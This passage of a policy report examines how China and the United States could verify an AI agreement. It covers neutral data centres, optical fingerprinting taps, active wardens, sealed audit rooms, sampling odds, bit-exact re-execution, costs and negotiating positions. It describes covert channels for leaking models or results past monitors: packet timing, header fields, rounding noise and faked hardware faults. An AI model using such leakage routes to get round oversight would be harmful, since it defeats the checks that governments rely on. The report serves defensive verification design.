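China and the United States could run the centre themselves, with equal numbers of staff and a rule that nothing enters or leaves without both countries' approval. Fewer people would see the secrets, and the two governments could probably set it up faster. But nobody could settle a dispute between them. If a test gave an unclear result and Beijing refused to let experts look at the records, Washington could only accept the refusal or threaten to leave.

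An international body could order a second test or publish its own finding. It could also include countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese and American companies rent computing power. Harack and colleagues think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to cooperate, but they don't say which arrangement they prefer. The body's staff would be a weak point, as they were for UNSCOM in Iraq. Rules like UNMOVIC's on independent employment would help, though neutral chip experts would be scarce.

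The two arrangements can be combined. An international body could employ the guards, keep the inspection records and rule on disputed results, while the two governments kept the decryption keys and supplied the computers. The body's staff could then delay a test, but they couldn't read a model, and a spy among them would need help from someone with access to the machines.

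## Optical taps that need no jointly trusted chip

A neutral data centre would still run on chips that both governments would have to trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, proposes a scheme that needs no such chips. It treats foreign chips as untrusted even after inspection, so each side would use its own chips to check the other's, much as Sandia planned for its seismic stations. Both sides would have to trust only simple things that inspectors can examine thoroughly, such as glass, cables and walls. Cankaya also wants the scheme to work in existing data centres and keep all secret data inside them, so no records would have to travel to neutral ground.

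### Fingerprints at the edge of the building

Suppose Washington wants to check a Chinese data centre that runs a chatbot. (Beijing would do the same in American data centres.) All the questions and answers travel in and out of the building through a small number of optical fibres. A network tap on these fibres computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those to Washington, while the Chinese operator stores the traffic itself. Months later, Washington can pick a fingerprint and demand the stored traffic that matches it.

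*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya and four colleagues, April 2026) describes the tap in detail and calls it a *Secure Gateway Device*. It would normally sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts its customers' traffic. An American processor would therefore read every question and answer, and the operator would need to be sure that the processor sent out only fingerprints.

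As with the addresses of data centres, someone can work out what a fingerprint covers by trying every possibility if there are few of them. A chatbot produces its answers in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model uses only about 200,000 different ones. If each fingerprint covered a single token and otherwise predictable data, Washington could read the answers. Using one fingerprint for every hundred packets would prevent this.

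### A splitter made of glass

A passive optical splitter divides a beam of light between two fibres. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together so that light leaks from one into the other. It has no transistors, software or power supply. Inspectors can look at it under a microscope, or plug in a replacement and take the original to a laboratory.

A splitter on the fibre to Washington gives the operator a copy of everything the American device sends. The operator's own computer calculates the same fingerprints from the stored traffic and compares them with the device's. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls this "watching the watchers", and it is also known as the "Glass Perimeter".

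Some links have to be one-way. For example, Washington needs to send in requests for records, but no secrets should come back along the same fibre. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. The sending end can also have a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end a sensor but no laser. The operator can add splitters to watch for light going the wrong way.

### Removing hidden signals

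The splitter copies the data, but a rigged American device might also hide a message in the timing of its light pulses or in slight changes of wavelength. So the fingerprints pass through a relay that the operator controls. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and resends it with a new laser and its own timing, which destroys any message hidden in the original light. Because the relay could also change the fingerprints, a second splitter after it returns a copy to the American device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

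The operator might also hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example to smuggle out the results of forbidden work done in the data centre. Every packet of data has a *header* with addresses and bookkeeping numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely. The sender could use port 5000 to convey a 0 and port 5001 to convey a 1. An *active warden*, an idea from Simmons, removes such signals by overwriting the numbers. It also holds packets for about a hundredth of a second and releases them on a fixed schedule.

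Some of the replacement numbers have to be random, because an attacker who could predict them might hijack a customer's connection. But if one side chose them, it could use them for its own hidden messages. The two sides therefore flip a coin together:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, both devices reveal their numbers.
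3. The warden combines the two, writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. From 1011 and 0110 it gets 1101.

The commitments ensure that the result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly. The devices prepare these numbers in advance to avoid slowing the traffic. Each side uses splitters to check that the warden inserted the right numbers.

### The sealed room

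A matching fingerprint proves that a record is genuine, but not that the declared model produced it or that the work was legal. To check this, both sides would use a sealed room inside the Chinese data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* puts three small groups of computers there. China supplies one, the United States another and a third party the last. An audit would go as follows:

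1. Washington sends in the fingerprints it has chosen, over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching records, the model and the settings it used.
3. Each group of computers checks the records against the fingerprints.
4. Each group repeats the computation and checks that it gives the recorded answer.
5. Each group runs software that judges whether the treaty allowed the model and its use.
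6. The groups compare verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through splitters and a relay, and both governments receive it.

The result can be very short. If nothing is wrong, it might list only the fingerprints that passed.

The room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the building, because the American computers in it hold the Chinese company's model and its customers' data. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might contain only three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard. But China has many data centres, and a room in each would add many places where data could leak. Sharing one room among several data centres would reduce that risk, but the data centres would then have to send encrypted secrets to it.

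A computer simple enough to be secure is too slow to run a large AI model, so Cankaya proposes pairing it with a fast, untrusted chip. The simple computer gives the fast chip the model and the customer's question, but not the recorded answer. A rigged chip can't fake a match to an answer it hasn't received, so the American team could use Huawei chips to run the model. But the operator supplies the model and the question, so the team would have to make sure that the operator hadn't hidden the answer in them for a rigged chip to find.

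### What 3,200 checks can find

Washington can detect misreporting by checking only a tiny share of the records. The sampling formula is the same as for inspecting chips. If the operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. That chance doesn't depend on the volume of traffic.

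But in an example from Cankaya's draft, 200,000 AI chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million. An operator that misreported only one request in a million could still hide 17,000 a day, and 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million checks. Before choosing the number of checks, negotiators would therefore have to decide how much hidden work they could tolerate.

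The longer a government cheats, the more likely the verifier is to catch it, because the government has to escape detection every day. Washington can also re-examine old fingerprints with better software, as long as the treaty requires the operator to keep the records.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Re-execution works best if the second run gives exactly the same answer as the first. AI chips often seem to give different answers, because they round their results and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A large model performs a huge number of additions, so a repeated run can produce a different word.

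If auditors accept small differences, the operator can use them to send the hidden messages that Harack and colleagues warned about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available for such messages. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the chips are always busy and the operator controls every answer, but it is by far the largest leak the design leaves open.

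The differences are largely predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly on Nvidia chips with widely used software. The results matched to the last bit whenever the chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and *batch size* (how many requests the chip handles together) stayed the same. The exceptions were some programs, which operators can avoid, that let parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so an operator would have to log one extra number per step. Earlier researchers had made results independent of the batch size, but their method reduced the chips' speed by about 20%.

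Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted the results of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small Chinese model. A Chinese verifier could therefore check work done on Nvidia chips without using any. The rounding errors would also expose an operator that lied about its chips or added undeclared requests to a batch. But Cankaya didn't design the program for speed, and leading models are far larger than Qwen 3 4B.

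A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data, might eventually replace the sealed room. One Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a 95% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.028% of computations. But existing proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them account for the chips' exact rounding.

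### Cost and prototypes

The parts for taps at the edge of a data centre look cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that they would cost $885,000 for a site with 200,000 AI chips, even with a hundred times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by the American company xAI. The estimate leaves out the sealed room, the guards and the shielding, which could easily cost more than the taps.

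Storage would cost more too. For a site with 100,000 chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a year of fingerprints would fill 200 petabytes and a year of outgoing traffic 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million. These figures are based on storing a separate fingerprint and about 200 bytes of packaging for every token, so more efficient storage could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

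The same paper estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Many of the parts are already on sale, and the German stock exchange uses 60 similar devices to record and timestamp its traffic. But nobody appears to have built a complete Secure Gateway Device. The paper's team has simulated one in software at about 39 million bits per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed a large data centre would need.

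The closest thing to a prototype is a test of the fingerprinting step, reported in Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*. An ordinary server kept up with a link of 400 billion bits per second when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but not when they were very short. A specialised Nvidia network processor reached less than half that speed.

The test also showed that the fastest methods pose a problem for a treaty, because they compute each fingerprint with a secret key. An operator without the key couldn't check what the American device was sending, but an operator who had it might be able to invent a different record with the same fingerprint, since these methods aren't designed to withstand someone who knows the key. BLAKE3, the only method tested that needs no key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Amodo plans to try an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure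 after manufacture. In theory, an FPGA costing about $4,000 could compute keyless fingerprints at full speed with capacity to spare.

Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme against determined attackers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field is at an early stage and short of people and money.

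### What the taps miss

Taps at the edge record what leaves the building, but they don't directly show what the chips inside are doing. The warden doesn't filter hidden instructions out of incoming traffic, since a customer's question can contain almost anything. An operator could use such instructions to start forbidden work, then smuggle out a short answer. To prevent this, auditors would also have to account for the chips' time, or fill their memory with random data to show that no hidden program was using it.

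Training is harder to check than answering questions. A training run can go on for weeks while little data enters or leaves the building, so auditors would need taps on the cables between the chips. Cankaya estimates that these would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, and the traffic is so heavy that they could record only random samples. Many of the newest chips are also connected by copper, and a glass splitter can't copy an electrical signal. A copper tap would need electronics to read the signal, and probably help from the company that makes the switches or signal boosters. For Nvidia's racks, that could mean asking Nvidia to build part of the verification equipment. Google's chips are in groups of more than 9,000, so a whole training run could take place within one group without passing through a tap between groups.

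A treaty could instead limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, so that the chips can run models for customers but can't train a large model efficiently. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected the two kinds of work differently, and Amodo has built a prototype. The limits would suit a ban on training at certain sites, but they wouldn't help check training that a treaty allowed.

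An operator could also try to bypass the taps with radio signals or small changes in power use. Cankaya suggests using jamming and electrical filters to keep such leaks below about a thousand bits a second, which would still be fast enough to send a short result.

Faults can leak information in both directions. If the American computers in the sealed room deliberately give a wrong verdict, no result leaves the room, which gives Washington one bit of information. The operator can also leak information by faking hardware failures. A site with 200,000 chips would normally have about 96 failures a day, and by choosing where each one cuts off an answer, the operator could send about 1,000 bits a day, enough for several encryption keys. The two sides would need to agree on the number of faults above which they would investigate.

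They would also need a procedure for false alarms. A check can fail because the operator cheated, but also because a software bug or cosmic ray changed the result. If one honest check in 100,000 failed, 3,200 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a month. Treating each as a violation would soon wreck the treaty, but accepting every excuse would let operators get away with cheating. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends first testing the system for typical errors and then agreeing on steps that reveal more data as suspicion grows, though it leaves the steps themselves to negotiators.

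### What each side still has to make for itself

The five points of control look more balanced than they do for an Nvidia chip, at least on paper. For an American tap in a Chinese data centre, they would be as follows:

| Point of control | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Design | The United States |
| Manufacture | American factories |
| Keys and firmware | The United States, although China sees everything the tap sends |
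| Data | China keeps the traffic; both governments get the fingerprints and verdicts |
| Power to disable | Whoever builds the part that forwards the traffic |

The warden relays every packet, so the data centre is cut off if the warden stops. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 chips earns $100,000 a day. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would lose about $78 million for each day it was cut off. An American warden could therefore work as a kill switch. China could avoid this by building the warden itself and letting the Americans check it through splitters. The American device that computes the fingerprints could work from a copy of the light, so it would be unable to block the traffic.

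Each country also has to make capable processors that it trusts. The prototypes so far rely heavily on American parts. The FPGA that Cankaya priced and the processor in Amodo's test server are both made by AMD. Chinese companies also make FPGAs, and slower ones would work for fingerprinting because the operator can divide the traffic among more of them.

Cankaya's standard is that a country should trust only chips made and assembled on its own soil. Most American AI chips don't meet it, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The small computers that compare results don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so American factories could supply them. The third party's computers may be harder to find, since few countries can make good processors without depending on the United States or China.

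Re-execution needs much more computing power. No result leaves the sealed room until all three groups of computers agree, so the slowest group limits how many checks can be done. If that group could do only 300 checks a day, the chance of finding 0.1% misreporting in a day would fall from 96% to 26%. An operator with something to hide would have a reason to supply slow computers, so the treaty should set a minimum number of checks a day.

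The United States may be at a disadvantage here. Independent researchers had already worked out much of how Nvidia's chips round their results, which made Cankaya's program possible. To check Huawei chips the same way, Americans would need Huawei to disclose how its chips round, or they would need enough of the chips to work it out themselves. They could also rerun the work on Huawei chips that had no access to the recorded answer.

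Optical taps don't help with data centres that a government doesn't declare, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts such sites outside its scope. If China or the United States kept 20,000 chips in a secret building, every audit of its declared sites could still find no violation. Each government would need a trustworthy count of the other's chips, starting at the factories, before it could rely on the taps.

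## Whether China and the United States would accept unequal control

Both governments would have to agree to any of these schemes before anyone installed a tap or opened a neutral data centre. By December 2026, their official talks on AI had produced no public plan for verification.

### The state of the talks

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart government talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva in 2024. Officials held a first session just before Xi visited Washington in September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). During that visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American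 text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement, but the official Chinese account doesn't support this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi only urges the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety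 cooperation* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading American voice in the talks, added a day later that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

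Neither government appears to have said publicly how it would verify an AI agreement or whose equipment it would accept. They have had little need to so far, because each can see whether the other attends meetings, and the military pledge is too vague to verify. Most of the tools in this report wouldn't help with that pledge anyway. A network tap, for example, can't show whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it.

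### What Americans want from the talks

Some American analysts would like to keep the talks at this level. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular exchanges between technical experts on how to test models and reduce a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither country would make its own restraint conditional on the other's. The proposal is based on the example of a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the governments negotiated only the statement's timing and setting, since each already favoured the policy for its own reasons.

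An exchange like this needs no verification, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. But it couldn't support a limit that either government had a strong reason to break.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but would leave those controls out of the safety talks.

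The Trump administration seems to see worldwide use of American hardware as a source of power. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wanted as much as possible of the world's AI output to come from "American models running on American hardware". Werbach's interpretation is that the administration believes this will preserve its leverage over increasingly powerful AI, though Krishnan does not mention leverage in the quoted remark. Bessent has been more direct about bargaining power, telling CNBC that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead".

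An administration that values this leverage has a reason to resist shared keys and jointly designed chips, because both would reduce it. Trump has also been wary of limits in general. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

AI companies have shown more interest in verification. In July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo builds such tools and would gain from funding for them. It says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, such as the claim that a group of chips is only running models and not training them.

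### What Chinese texts say

Official Chinese texts are no more specific about equipment, but they give some idea of what Beijing would object to. Both governments' September announcements refer to a relationship based on fairness and reciprocity, and Xi repeated the phrase in Shenzhen. It would be hard to apply that phrase to an arrangement in which American companies held the keys to Chinese data centres and no Chinese company held the keys to American ones. The wording is weak evidence of Beijing's position, however, because diplomats use such language about almost every subject.

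Fudan University's article on the May summit says more explicitly that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains that it sees as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure". Three research assistants wrote the article, so it isn't a statement of government policy, though Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia are consistent with this claim.

The article also calls the chip dispute the most easily verified test of whether each side is sincere about the AI dialogue. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip exports out of that dialogue. If Chinese officials share the Fudan view, Beijing could judge even a fair verification scheme from Washington by the latest export rule. One such rule, on remote access to chips, took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

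### The argument for refusal

A Chinese official could argue against American-controlled verification tools as follows:

1. American control makes hidden access possible.
2. China can't rule out that such access exists.
3. Washington would probably use it.
4. The expected loss is greater than what China would gain from the agreement.

American control makes hidden access possible, but the risk is much greater with an Nvidia chip than with an American tap that only copies the traffic and reports through a Chinese relay. The risk is therefore a reason to reject particular tools, but a much weaker reason to reject the rest.

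China can't prove that a finished AI chip has no hidden functions, but it can make spying much harder by controlling what leaves the data centre. These controls don't protect against a chip programmed to stop working on a certain date, so China would have to limit that danger by keeping essential services on other hardware.

The Crypto AG operation and the reported eavesdropping through UNSCOM both support the Chinese official's view that Washington would use hidden access. But a backdoor in treaty equipment would be riskier for Washington than either. If Chinese engineers found it, Beijing could leave the agreement and resume whatever the agreement had limited, and Nvidia would probably lose customers well beyond China.

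Spying is also more tempting than sabotage because it can go unnoticed for years. Shutting down a country's AI chips would be immediately obvious and would probably work only once, so Washington would have reason to save it for a war or a severe crisis. Beijing might reasonably think spying fairly likely and a shutdown unlikely, but still fear the shutdown more.

Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on numbers that nobody knows. The following toy calculation uses invented ones. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to China, exploitation would cost it 100, and *p* is the chance of exploitation over the agreement's lifetime. The expected value of signing is then

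10 − 100*p*

China should refuse once *p*, the total chance of exploitation, passes 10%. The agreement is worth 5 to China when *p* is 5% and −10 when it is 20%. Even a 1% chance of exploitation each year would bring *p* above 10% in the eleventh year.

The threshold is the gain divided by the loss, so negotiators can raise it by increasing the gain or reducing the loss. If China kept its military computing away from the equipment, and the equipment couldn't disable anything, the loss might fall to 25. China could then accept a risk of up to 40%. But an agreement that constrained American AI only modestly, as McGuire suggests, might be worth 3 to China instead of 10. With a loss of 100, China should then refuse any risk above 3%. Washington would therefore find it hardest to persuade China to accept unequal control of the equipment together with unequal limits on AI.

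If every step of the argument holds, it justifies refusing the equipment, but it justifies refusing the agreement only if Washington insists on that equipment.

### China already uses American chips

ByteDance, Tencent and others have bought H200s, so China already accepts some risk of American spying or sabotage. Its decision should depend on how much risk an agreement would add. In the toy calculation, suppose the chance of exploitation is 6% without an agreement and 12% with one. The 12% is above the threshold, but the agreement adds only 6 percentage points. China's expected loss from that added risk is 6, less than the 10 it gains, so it should sign.

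This reply is good where a treaty would check American chips already in Chinese commercial data centres, but weaker elsewhere. Beijing has discouraged the use of American chips in government and national security work, so most of the risk there would come from the treaty. Beijing can also stop buying Nvidia's chips, as it has shown, but it couldn't remove verification equipment without breaking the treaty. The fewer American chips China uses, the less risk it runs without a treaty, and the more risk American verification equipment would add.

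### Unequal treaties

States have accepted very unequal arrangements before. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five countries may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them. The other members must also open their nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the five choose which of their sites to open.

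The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide to what China would accept, because China is one of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. China spent years denouncing the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992, with that status. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had or wanted nuclear weapons, never joined. Most of the countries that accepted non-nuclear status had no such weapons to give up, and many had an American or Soviet ally to protect them. China has the world's second-largest AI industry and no ally that could protect it in the same way.

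The inequality also differs in kind. Members without nuclear weapons accept stricter duties, but an international agency inspects them, and they don't have to run their reactors on equipment that a rival could switch off.

### Making the exposure mutual

If Chinese devices checked American data centres in the same way, each government could spy on or sabotage the other, and both would know it. Amodo cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists took their own instruments to a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to measure a nuclear explosion, and Soviet scientists took theirs to the American test site in Nevada to do the same.

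Mutual exposure would discourage sabotage more than spying. A government that shut down its rival's chips could expect the same in return. The United States would have more computing to lose, since its companies own far more of the world's total. Spying is harder to deter because the victim may never find out. Mutual spying might also favour China, because American companies have more AI secrets worth stealing.

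For the same reasons, Washington might be the one to refuse. American regulators stopped approving new Huawei telecoms equipment in 2022, and Congress decided that Oracle's supervision was not enough to make TikTok safe. Letting Huawei's devices into data centres that train the most advanced American models would be inconsistent with those decisions. A Chinese device could be very simple, such as a fingerprinting tap that American engineers had taken apart and whose output they controlled. If Washington refused even that, it would find it hard to argue that China should trust the data from Nvidia's chips.

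### The coverage gap

Tools built into American chips can't check Chinese ones. Chinese suppliers already account for more than half of AI chip sales in China, but older American chips keep running for years, so the country's total stock changes more slowly.

The American share of China's computing power could still fall quickly. Suppose American chips provide 70% of that power, and each year China adds half as much computing power as it already has, with 80% of the addition coming from Chinese chips. Even if no existing chips are replaced, the American share falls to 53% after one year, 42% after two and 35% after three.

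The percentages would also understate the gap, because Beijing decides which chips do which work. It could run shopping assistants on American chips and use Huawei's for anything it wanted to hide. Verification that relied on Nvidia's built-in tools might then cover most of China's harmless computing but very little of the rest.

Washington would have to trust Huawei's reports, inspect Huawei's chips or use equipment that works with any chip. Beijing's argument for refusing American control would also apply to Washington here, though Washington's main fear would be that a forbidden training run could be hidden on Huawei's chips. Random inspections would be good at detecting such a run, because a large one needs thousands of chips.

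But Beijing might resist such inspections even if it planned to comply. Inspectors who counted chips at Chinese factories could also see which foreign machines had made them, and inspectors who opened a Huawei processor might learn where its memory came from. Both facts would help American officials enforce export controls. The treaty could forbid them to use the information, but Beijing would have little way to check that they obeyed.

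American export policy makes the gap grow faster. Fudan University cites a report by the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution that restrictions could speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain. The bill to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China would therefore reduce the share of Chinese computing that American-made tools could check. Selling China more American chips would raise that share, but it would also give China more computing power, which the controls are meant to prevent. Americans who want to keep hardware control as leverage could probably get more for it in a negotiation now than in five years, because it is losing value.

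### How draft agreements divide control

MIRI's technical governance team has written a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s working at full speed would reach in under 12 days. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These limits are severe enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted maximum.

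China and the United States would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Each country would also verify the other's compliance independently, using inspections, whistleblowers and its own intelligence, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or the technical body's.

The table compares this with three other arrangements.

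| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | Who checks them | Who can stop forbidden computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose | Each government, for itself | Nobody | Each government, at home |
| The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose | The US–China council | A technical body, and each government independently | The member states, through sanctions or by disrupting forbidden projects |
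| FlexHEG with the two governments as approvers | Both, by signing the same rules | Processors that both helped design | The processors; either government, by refusing to renew the rules |
| Chips that run only with an American licence | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Scher and colleagues' council gives China and the United States an equal say in decisions, but not equal control over the verification equipment. If the evidence came from the security features of Nvidia's chips, Chinese members would be voting on reports signed with an American company's keys. Independent verification helps, because Beijing could check those reports against its own sources, but it would need access to American data centres to check reports about American computing.

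The draft would also require bigger sacrifices from Washington than McGuire's modest constraints. Scher and colleagues accept that it would end the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information, and they say the political will for it doesn't yet exist. For China, ending that lead would be a large gain. If that raised the value of the agreement in the toy calculation from 10 to 30, China could tolerate a 30% chance of exploitation. It might then accept some American equipment that it would reject under a weaker deal.

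Independent verification also requires competent institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The American centre with the most testing experience, CAISI, relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has several ministries and a network of technical institutes with a stake in the subject, but none is clearly in charge. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

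Scher and colleagues warn that delay would make verification harder as AI hardware spreads and supply bottlenecks loosen. Their plan depends on those bottlenecks because it tracks new chips from production onward and controls exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to keep them from escaping monitoring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel here than it was for China, because two powers would run the system and press everyone else to join, with sanctions if necessary.

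Some of those other countries make the chips. The council could admit states with particular influence over AI development, which seems to include the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Beijing doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state and would almost certainly refuse it a seat, so the council would need another way to get TSMC's production records.
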